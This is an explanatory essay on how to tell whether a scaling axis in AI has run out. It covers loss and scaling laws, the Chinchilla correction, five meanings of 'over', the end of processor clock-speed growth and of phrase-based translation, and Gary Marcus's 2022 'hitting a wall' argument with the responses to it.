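# How to Tell When a Scaling Axis in AI Is Exhausted

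## What a scaling axis is, and what it can mean for one to run out

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a system by increasing its inputs, such as computing power or training text, without changing its basic design. Much of the progress since 2020 in the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude has come from scaling. A scaling axis is one input that developers can increase. A paradigm is a general method with several such axes. In the current paradigm, developers train large neural networks to predict data and then train them further. Since 2022, critics, journalists and some developers have occasionally announced that an axis, or the whole paradigm, has run out. To check such a claim, one needs to know which input it concerns and how much improvement the earlier trend predicted.

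### Three stages, each with its own input

Pretraining comes first. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. So "pretraining" covers three quantities, compute, parameters and tokens, and any two determine the third.

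The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. The inputs are the compute used for attempts and a stock of suitable tasks. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. The harness, the software around the model, lets it apply what it knows.

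Compute spent while answering is the newest of these inputs. A model can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and developers can let that reasoning run longer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it published a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and it also rose with the logarithm of compute spent while answering. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm" and that the company was still early in exploring it, according to Fortune (2025). "Axis" is a better word than "paradigm" for what o1 added, because o1 was still a large network that had first learned to predict text.

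Developers can trade these inputs against one another. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, says in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that a bigger model can cost less than a small one if it needs far fewer tokens to reach an equally good answer. A drop in answering-time compute may therefore mean only that the developer has shifted spending to another input.

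### Loss, or log-perplexity

The usual measure of pretraining is loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.03 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.51, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, 3.01, is the model's loss on the sentence. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

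Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity. Its exponential is the perplexity. In the example the perplexity is about 20, the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to 20 possible words. In practice developers compute the average over a large held-out dataset of text that the model did not see in training.

No model can reach zero loss on real text, because a phrase like "I really like" has many reasonable endings. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the loss on the next token cannot fall below the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains in the language itself once the preceding tokens are given. The value of this limit, the loss floor, is unknown, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,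 the November 2026 essay in which OpenAI published loss figures for its own models.

Loss measures progress well during pretraining but poorly after it. Pachocki writes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because the score changes with the dataset and with how text is cut into tokens, an objection thezvi raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. And a given fall in loss can't be used to predict which abilities will come with it. In 2024, AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made this a central argument against confident extrapolation. Scaling laws describe perplexity, it argued, but users care about new abilities, and no known law governs those. Pachocki draws a far more optimistic conclusion,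 but he agrees that it was not clear beforehand that particular capabilities would appear at particular values of the loss.

### The scaling law and its diminishing returns

The relation between loss and compute has a simple form:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with an amount of compute C. E is the loss floor. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove. A is the reducible loss at C = 1, and it depends on the dataset and on the unit in which C is measured. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying compute by ten reduces it to 10^(−α) of what it was.

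Kaplan and colleagues fitted such curves to Transformer models, the kind of network that nearly all language models use, and found an exponent for compute of about 0.050. Take that value, a reducible loss of 0.40 to begin with, and an invented floor of 1.60:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.400 | 2.000 | |
| 10× | 0.357 | 1.957 | 0.043 |
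| 100× | 0.318 | 1.918 | 0.039 |
| 1,000× | 0.283 | 1.883 | 0.035 |

Each row costs ten times as much as the row above it, and the reduction in loss is about 11 percent smaller. These losses follow the power law exactly, but the curve flattens sharply when they are plotted against money spent, and someone looking at it may well conclude wrongly that scaling has stopped working. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that because the relations are power laws "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". A gain well below the expected one would be evidence against the law, for instance 0.010 from the third tenfold increase instead of the expected 0.035.

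Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that these returns are poor. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss means doubling compute twenty times, a factor of about a million. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources and would hardly celebrate it. The essay calls the laws a proof of "poor but predictable scaling". It also says that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but that they do this by lowering the constant in the scaling law, not by changing the exponent. Progress can therefore look impressive per year but not per unit of compute.

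Cagnetta and colleagues propose that the exponent for training text is so small because of how words in language are correlated. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and the correlation fades as a power of the distance, with an exponent they call β. A model can use a correlation only once it has been trained on enough text to distinguish it from sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. More text therefore lets the model use words from further back, but only slowly extends that range. The benefit of looking further back also fades, with a second exponent, γ. Together, these relationships give a data exponent of γ/(2β), with no further parameters to fit. The prediction matched the measured curves for small models that the researchers trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Nobody has shown that it holds at the size of a commercial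 model, and it applies only when data is the bottleneck.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, describes the general law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. A forecaster who extends the line is assuming that the regime stays the same.

### An axis depends on what else is held fixed

Kaplan and colleagues attached a condition to their curves. Model size, data and compute each pay off as predicted only while neither of the others is the bottleneck; if a developer holds size or data fixed and raises the other, returns fall away. A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from DeepMind, makes the reason visible:

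L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor. The second term is the loss that comes from having only N parameters, and the third is the loss that comes from training on only D tokens. (A and α are not the same numbers as in the compute law.)

Suppose the size term and the data term each stand at 0.20, and both exponents are 0.30, so that a tenfold increase in size or data halves the corresponding term. If a developer makes the model ten times larger and leaves the data alone, the loss falls by 0.10. The next two tenfold increases lower it by 0.05 and 0.025, and the total reduction never reaches 0.20, however large the model. The data term, which is half of the original reducible loss, remains and could be reduced with more text, but a chart of loss against model size would make scaling look exhausted. If the developer had used the first hundredfold rise in compute for ten times the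 parameters and ten times the text, the loss would have fallen by 0.20, against 0.15 from size alone. After a second hundredfold rise, the total reductions would be 0.30 and 0.19.

Something close to this happened between 2020 and 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, because they found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. This advice seems at odds with their finding that doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens. Developers followed the advice with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion),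 and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), all trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and data. All three put the exponents for size and data close to 0.5, which means raising both in equal proportion. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of their models were also very small. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's group at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the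 same compute budget as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Two large runs are limited evidence, as the group acknowledged, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other groups that have since found roughly equal scaling, with some sensitivity to data quality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) restates the result as a nearly constant ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

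The correction also invalidated an early forecast of exhaustion. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that if data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted by their compute law would eventually be lower than so little data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (9 × 10^23 FLOP) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that Transformer language models might reach their maximum performance there. GPT-4 used about twenty times that compute, by Forethought's figures, and was plainly better than its predecessors. The forecast had assumed that data would grow slowly, which was no longer true once developers increased data in step with model size.

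Including a floor, E, in the loss formula also raises the exponents. Kaplan's formula had no E, so its exponent of 0.05 describes the total loss. The robustness study, which includes a floor, works with exponents near 0.35 for both size and data. When compute is divided optimally between the two, the reducible loss falls as roughly the 0.175th power of compute. Halving it then takes about 50 times the compute, compared with a million times at an exponent of 0.05. The table above is therefore on the pessimistic side, because it applies the smaller exponent to the reducible loss. Forethought notes that the Chinchilla loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes and takes this as a sign of still worse scaling, but any floor above zero would bend the line in that direction. When E is unknown, a flattening curve can mean a small exponent or a nearby floor, and the data may not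 show which.

### Giant models and more compute

In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that he thought the era of "these giant models" was coming to an end, and that the company would make them better in other ways. The Decoder's *Large language models* reported that he was objecting to the parameter count as a measure of progress, and allowed that the count might keep rising. But the remark made the headline of Meyer (2023), *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, and circulated as an admission that scaling had ended.

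VentureBeat linked Altman's remark to a shortage of GPUs, the chips on which developers train models. It also quoted Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival company Cohere, who thought the remark reflected a technical observation that "we may have made models larger than necessary". Gomez's explanation amounts to the Chinchilla correction. By June, Altman was telling developers in London that people had misread him. He said OpenAI's future models would be two or three times bigger than GPT-4, not millions of times bigger, Fortune (2023) reported. According to The Decoder, he also said that the scaling law still applied.

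Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can keep a model the same size and still raise compute for years by adding text. Meta came close to doing this with its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took about 20 times the training compute of the original Llama model of roughly the same size, according to AI Snake Oil. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, far more than Chinchilla's 20. Using that much text is wasteful if training is the only cost, but it makes sense for a model that will answer millions of questions, because a small model is cheaper to run each time. Giant models fell out of favor for a while in those years, but training compute kept rising.

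### Five things that "over" can mean

Within weeks, people had interpreted Altman's remark in at least three ways, and later claims have been no clearer. People who say that scaling is over may mean any of the following.

1. Nobody can raise the input any further, because the supply has run short. In the spring of 2023 customers sometimes waited months for GPUs, even from the largest cloud providers. A shortage leaves open what more of the input would have achieved.

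2. Developers could raise the input and decide against it, for reasons of cost or policy. Altman's "two or three times" was a decision of this kind. Policy could have the same effect: Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits, partly in terms of perplexity, and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. If they did, the loss curve would go flat with nothing exhausted.

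3. Developers raised the input by a large amount, kept the other inputs in step, and got much less than the earlier trend predicted. This is saturation. To establish it one needs a reference curve, the trend with its range of uncertainty as it stood before the claim, because shrinking gains alone are what the law predicts.

4. The yardstick has reached its ceiling. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2, and there the climb had to end: about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so that no honest score can go much above 93, as Understanding AI explains. The models may be improving as fast as before, and this test can no longer register it.

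5. The whole method has failed, either because no axis is worth extending any longer or because a rival method has displaced it. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made a claim of this kind when he called large language models a dead end. Altman, in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, answered that betting against their scaling "feels quite misguided".

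The last claim needs far more evidence than the third, though people often conflate the two in public debate. Progress can be slow along one axis and fast along another. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that after September 2024 the best scores rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models and by only 6 a year among models without reasoning training. Someone who watched only the second group would have seen slow progress while newer axes were producing faster gains within the same paradigm.

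Supply and cost are harder to distinguish. AI Snake Oil argues that asking when companies will "run out" of training data isn't meaningful, because they can always get more at a rising price. That seems right for text and probably for chips, and it means that companies could relieve most shortages by paying more. The distinction still matters when no budget could produce the input in time.

People also misunderstand each other because they measure progress differently. In late 2024, when people were arguing over whether scaling was done, Nathan Lambert wrote in *Scaling realities*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that both sides could be right, because scaling was still working at a technical level while the improvement an average user noticed was slowing. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes will not notice a fall in loss that matters a lot to a programmer.

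Each of these meanings implies a different forecast. A chip shortage ends when factories deliver more, and progress may then resume its old pace or even catch up to the old trend line. Saturation gives no reason to expect such a recovery. A benchmark at its ceiling provides no evidence about whether progress will continue or slow over the next year, so the forecaster needs a harder test. AI Snake Oil points out that the trend line itself will not give warning, because growth can stop abruptly when companies change their priorities.

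For investors, the value of hardware depends on whether scarcity or saturation is limiting progress. If chips are scarce, each additional chip is worth more, but if pretraining has saturated, a data centre built for it is worth less, unless its owner can use it for reinforcement learning or for answering users. Forethought argues that revenue may rise much faster than any technical measure of quality, in which case a company could sensibly keep paying for an axis with poor technical returns.

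Regulators have to choose a quantity to watch. A limit on perplexity would track pretraining closely but miss gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so thezvi objects that it leaves out at least half the picture. A limit on training compute would miss improvements in efficiency. An agency that mistook a chip shortage for saturation might relax its oversight because it believed progress had ended, and progress could then resume when more chips arrived.

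## Two endings from earlier technology: processor clock speed and phrase-based translation

Developing criteria for exhaustion requires examples of real endings, and two older technologies provide them. Processor clock speed rose for two decades and stopped rising around 2005, but computers kept getting faster. Phrase-based machine translation, the method behind early Google Translate, gave way to neural networks in 2016, while more data was still improving the phrase-based method.

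### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz is a billion per second. If nothing else about the processor changes, doubling the clock speed halves the time a program takes. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 ran at 16 megahertz, and by the end of 2004 its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, nearly 240 times as fast. Over those years, rising clock speed was the main reason ordinary processors improved.

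Chipmakers achieved this by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Robert Dennard and his co-authors explained in 1974 why shrinking worked so well. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose each new generation of transistors is 0.7 times as long and as wide as the last, and the designer lowers the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of what it was, and because smaller transistors switch sooner, the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or 0.48 of the old value. Its area becomes 0.7², or 0.49. Power per square millimeter therefore stays about the same, and a chipmaker can fit twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 40 percent faster without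 better cooling. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

It failed because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through transistors that should be off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or 0.98 of the old power, in half the area, so the power density doubles. Even with the clock speed unchanged, the density rises by 43 percent. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), which summarizes a New York Times report, quotes Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, as saying "Classical scaling is dead." It reports that the thinnest parts of a transistor were by then only five or six layers of atoms thick and leaked current and heat.

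That May, Intel canceled its next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, along with Jayhawk, a server chip with the same architecture, and brought forward its processors with two cores (two processors on one piece of silicon), as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. In October it also dropped a heavily promoted 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Customers would instead get a 3.8-gigahertz chip with twice as much fast on-chip memory, according to *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*, a news report from that week. Clock speeds have stayed at roughly 4 to 6 gigahertz since. If they had kept rising by 40 percent per generation, or about every two years, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2024.

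### How far Intel chose to stop

Accounts of the cancellation differ. Intel publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times article quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). But an Intel spokesman, Bill Kircos, told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that moving to dual-core chips made more business sense. Kircos had an obvious reason to say this, but an outside analyst, Gordon Haff, partly agreed with him. In *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, Haff says that Intel certainly faced major engineering challenges and could "most likely" have overcome them, but that it had become confident that dual-core chips were a workable alternative. The accounts are compatible if heat made each extra gigahertz harder to achieve and Intel had a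 better use for its engineers.

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a trend can end without notice, and clock speed is one of their examples. In their account, manufacturers stopped competing on clock speed because they judged further increases too costly and mostly pointless, since the processor was no longer the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with aircraft speeds, which leveled off in the 1970s as fuel became more important to the market. They expect the end of language-model scaling to be a business decision too, and hard to predict.

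They are right that nobody could have predicted the 2004 stop from a chart of clock speeds up to 2003. But engineers who looked at power had a warning. Haff said that the Pentium 4 was already far out on the power-density curve, and Tejas reportedly needed even more power than the chip it was to replace. A forecaster who tracked how many more watts each speed increase required would have had better grounds for expecting a stop than one who tracked only gigahertz, though the date of the decision would still have been hard to predict.

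### How performance kept rising

The dual-core chips soon improved on single-core ones. A 3.0-gigahertz Core 2 Duo used at most 65 watts, against 84 watts for a single-core 2.8-gigahertz Pentium 4, and did much more work per clock cycle, according to doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*. But extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, extra cores can make it at most ten times faster. Performance has risen more slowly since 2005 than it did when clock speeds were climbing.

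Specialized chips brought larger gains for some kinds of work. Graphics processors (GPUs) contain many simple processing units that work in parallel, which suits neural networks. Google designed a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, for neural networks alone. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that this chip translated a test set in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors. The GPU took the longest, at 3,028 seconds, partly because the program kept moving data back and forth.

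This was mainly saturation, one of the five things that "over" can mean, provided we treat miniaturization as the input and clock speed as one measure of its results. In the week of the cancellation, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, said that the company was still committed to shrinking its transistors, down to 45 nanometers. The industry kept shrinking them, and although clock speed changed little, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. The paradigm of improving silicon chips by shrinking their transistors therefore survived, although it had lost one of its main benefits.

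Intel had also recently introduced a new numbering scheme for its processors, meant to stop customers from judging performance by gigahertz. The change was reasonable because buyers wanted fast computers and the new chips were faster at similar clock speeds, even though it looks like Intel dropped a measure just as it stopped doing well on it. When an AI developer proposes a new measure after progress on an old one has stalled, the test is likewise whether the systems do more of what people use them for.

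### Phrase-based translation

For more than a decade the best translation programs worked with phrases. Developers collected millions of sentences with their human translations, and training produced a large table of short phrases, their possible translations and a probability for each. A second component, the language model, estimated how natural a candidate translation was. To translate a sentence x, the program looked for the sentence y with the highest value of

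Pr(y) × Pr(x | y)

Pr(y) comes from the language model, and Pr(x | y), the probability of the original given the translation, comes from the phrase table. The language models of the time were n-gram models, which estimated the probability of each word from counts of how often it had followed the preceding few words in a body of text. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that the language model was the easier component to scale because it could use any text in the target language, while the phrase table needed translated text.

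Researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. At a conference in 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a chart on which each doubling of the training text raised the score by about the same amount. *First Tragedy, then Parse* includes one co-author's recollection that the audience was visibly shaken by the thought that scale had made years of their research irrelevant.

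*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) scaled the approach to 2 trillion tokens, comparable to the training text of some modern models. Its language model held up to 300 billion n-grams. To keep the computation manageable, it used a crude method called Stupid Backoff to score word sequences absent from the training text. As the data grew, the quality of this method approached that of one requiring more computation. *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini, 2012) summarizes the result as a straight-line rise in BLEU with the logarithm of the number of tokens, from billions to trillions. Each doubling of the data therefore gave an equal gain, and a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

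Turchi and colleagues measured the gain for whole systems by increasing the translated text and the language model's text together. They trained on random samples of two large collections and plotted the average score at each size. When the test sentences came from the same source as the training text, each doubling added about 2.1 BLEU points for Chinese to English and 1.5 for French to English. The gain was only about 0.6 points on news articles from elsewhere. They saw no slowdown as the French collection approached 20 million sentence pairs. Adding text to n-gram models still helped in 2014, when models built on 975 billion tokens of web text added between 0.5 and 1.4 points to translations into various languages.

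### The switch to neural translation

Neural translation replaces the phrase table and the separate language model with a single network that learns to turn one sentence into another. Google adopted it in 2016, and Wu and colleagues reported that the new system made about 60 percent fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one. They measured this reduction as the share of the gap between the phrase-based system's score and the human translators' score that the neural system closed. For each language pair, bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.885, the neural system 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the neural system closed 87 percent of the gap. Across six language directions, the share ranged from 58 to 87 percent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences were fairly simple and stood alone,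 so the scores may overstate how well both systems translate.

Neural systems also did better in other evaluations. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) had people mark individual mistakes and found 54 percent fewer in the neural output. It also notes that in the main public competition of 2016, human judges rated neural systems significantly better in 8 of the 9 language directions where teams had entered them.

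A comparison of the two methods at equal amounts of data gives the best view of what happened. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish, on samples of a collection of 386 million words. These are some of their BLEU scores:

| Words of translated text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a large language model | Neural |
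|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

With little data the neural system was useless, but it overtook the phrase-based system at about 15 million words and kept pulling ahead. Over the last four doublings of the data, the phrase-based system gained about 0.9 points per doubling and the neural system about 1.35. The phrase-based system's gains were down from about 1.4 points per doubling over the first six, but they were still substantial, and a larger language model added another 2 points. At 0.9 points per doubling, the phrase-based system without the larger model would have needed about eight times as much text to reach the neural system's score of 31.1, and with that much text the neural system would have been further ahead.

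Few people could have predicted this from the comparisons available in 2014. *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (2014) tested neural language models as a replacement for n-gram models inside a translation system. The n-gram models performed better by a decent margin when memory was plentiful, and the paper predicted "only modest gains" from larger neural models. That was a fair reading of the experiment, but the experiment kept the rest of the old system, and the method that later succeeded replaced that system entirely.

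Neural translation's rate of improvement was more informative than its level at any one time. On a public English-to-French test, a strong phrase-based system scored 37.0. According to figures collected by Wu and colleagues, a single six-layer neural network published in 2015 scored 31.5, which on its own suggested that the phrase-based system was the better bet. But another network scored 37.7 in mid-2016, and Google's reached 38.95 that September.

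### Why each ending needs its own test

Miniaturization stopped delivering higher clock speeds but the paradigm continued, so saturation of an axis isn't enough to end a paradigm. Nor is it necessary, since researchers abandoned phrase-based translation while more data was still improving it. Two cases can't establish how often an axis saturates and its paradigm ends together, and saturation may well make a paradigm's end more likely, for instance by prompting researchers to look for alternatives.

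The end of clock-speed scaling helped bring about the end of phrase-based translation, which is another reason not to treat the two cases as a sample. When Dennard scaling broke down, chipmakers turned to parallel designs, and researchers found that GPUs were good at training neural networks. Saphra and colleagues argue that this hardware created the conditions for neural translation.

A test for saturation compares a method only with its own earlier trend. In 2015 this test would have correctly shown that phrase-based translation was still improving reasonably well, but an investor would have been wrong to conclude that the method had a future. A test for whether a paradigm is finished has to check whether a rival does better on the same measure with the same inputs, and how fast the rival is improving. It also has to cover the paradigm's other axes, because a test of clock speed alone would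 have wrongly suggested in 2005 that the silicon chip was finished.

An axis can also remain useful after the paradigm it belonged to is replaced. More translated text helped neural systems even more than it had helped phrase-based ones, so researchers who had spent years collecting it could continue their work, unlike those who had spent the same years improving phrase tables.

### Are limits in AI physical?

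One objection to using clock speed as a model is that its limit came from physics. Leakage current and heat would have stopped any chipmaker. Learning algorithms face no obvious limit of this kind, and a limit in software may disappear as soon as someone has a better idea.

The objection is partly right. Physical limits tend to last, and twenty years of effort have not restored the old growth in clock speed. Limits in AI have sometimes disappeared much sooner. Kaplan and colleagues' forecast of where language models might reach their maximum performance failed once developers divided their compute differently. Engineers could also calculate a chip's power density before they built it, whereas AI developers have no theory that predicts when adding more of an input will stop improving performance. Anyone who reports saturation in AI should therefore give the date and the training method, because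 a new method may overturn the finding.

But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Intel could probably have kept raising clock speeds for a while, but physics made this expensive and the company chose to stop. Physics also affects the price of AI training, which runs on chips and electricity. Pretraining loss has a floor too, although reaching it would not stop progress from reinforcement learning. Phrase-based translation was software, and no law of physics ended it. Its fate is the closer precedent for a claim that large language models as a whole are finished.

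## The 2022 claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall"

The best-known early claim that scaling had reached its limits appeared in Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Nautilus published in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, had already written in a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning*, that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and he dated his first warning to 2012.

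### The article's argument

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers and is the technique behind all large language models. Marcus described it as a way of recognizing patterns that works well enough when mistakes do little harm, such as when a phone misses a few photos of a rabbit. A driverless car, however, can kill someone with one error. He thought such systems were especially likely to fail on cases unlike their training data. One example was a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the road. Another came from a test of GPT-3 that he had run with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

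Marcus doubted that scale would fix this. He wrote that Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the laws are only observations, like Moore's law about chips, and might not hold forever. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", because models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. According to a Google paper he cited, larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

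He recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does when it replaces x with 12 wherever x occurs, so it works the same way on cases nobody has seen before. His most striking evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for each play. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. A contest on the same task is the right kind of evidence that a method has a serious rival, but this one covered only one game. Neural translation, by contrast, beat the phrase-based method in many languages and was also improving faster.

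Marcus's sentence about models larger than GPT-3 is the easiest of these claims to check against later results. It names model size as the axis and gives four yardsticks, but it gives no threshold or date and is hedged with "may" and "perhaps". Marcus had opened the article with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought it obvious that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. Marcus could hold that forecast against Hinton because it had a task and, unlike Marcus's own claim, a deadline.

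Marcus's evidence that scaling was faltering came largely from Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3 but was trained on no more text. In the same month as his article, Hoffmann's group published its Chinchilla results, which showed that a smaller model trained on more text did better with the same compute. At least some of what Marcus took for a limit to scaling was therefore probably a limit to enlarging models without training them on more text.

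### The replies and the next models

Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that several leaders of the field responded with ridicule. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote that AI was not hitting a wall, and that "cars with AI-powered driving assistance aren't hitting walls" either. Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Neither reply named a measure that could prove Marcus wrong. LeCun has since become a skeptic himself. NDTV reports in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) that he said in November 2026 that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, a skill he said most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours.

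GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after the article, scored nearly twice as high as GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions. A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that such an advance was hard to reconcile with the article's title.

Newer models have also solved many of the problems that Marcus listed as AI failures. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how he published questions that an early model got wrong and took the errors as a sign that researchers should invest in other approaches. GPT-3 answered most of them correctly. He then published 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

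In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander reconstructs the reasoning behind such lists. As Alexander understands him, Marcus infers from a model's ridiculous mistakes that it lacks a specific skill, world-modeling, and that more data can only give it something like a giant lookup table. Alexander replies that people don't have a clean world model either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did a little better than the model.

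A model's failure on a particular question is evidently a poor predictor of how the next model will do. But Marcus kept finding new failures, so his complaint about reliability still stood after each new model. A better test would draw questions at random from a fixed pool and track the error rate from one model to the next.

Of the four yardsticks, reasoning has clearly improved. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several proof-checking programs. Marcus has a better case on truthfulness. In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still listed the ability to "not make stuff up" first among the things that people manage and machines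 struggle with. The gains in reasoning do not refute the 2022 sentence outright, because it was about larger models, and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer answers.

### Later versions of the claim

In April 2024, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus disputed a statement by the business professor Ethan Mollick that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. Marcus was right that the study Mollick had linked to didn't measure capabilities. It measured the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. But rising efficiency isn't evidence of a plateau, since a developer with a fixed budget can spend the savings on a better model. Marcus added that a lot could change quickly if a plateau was near.

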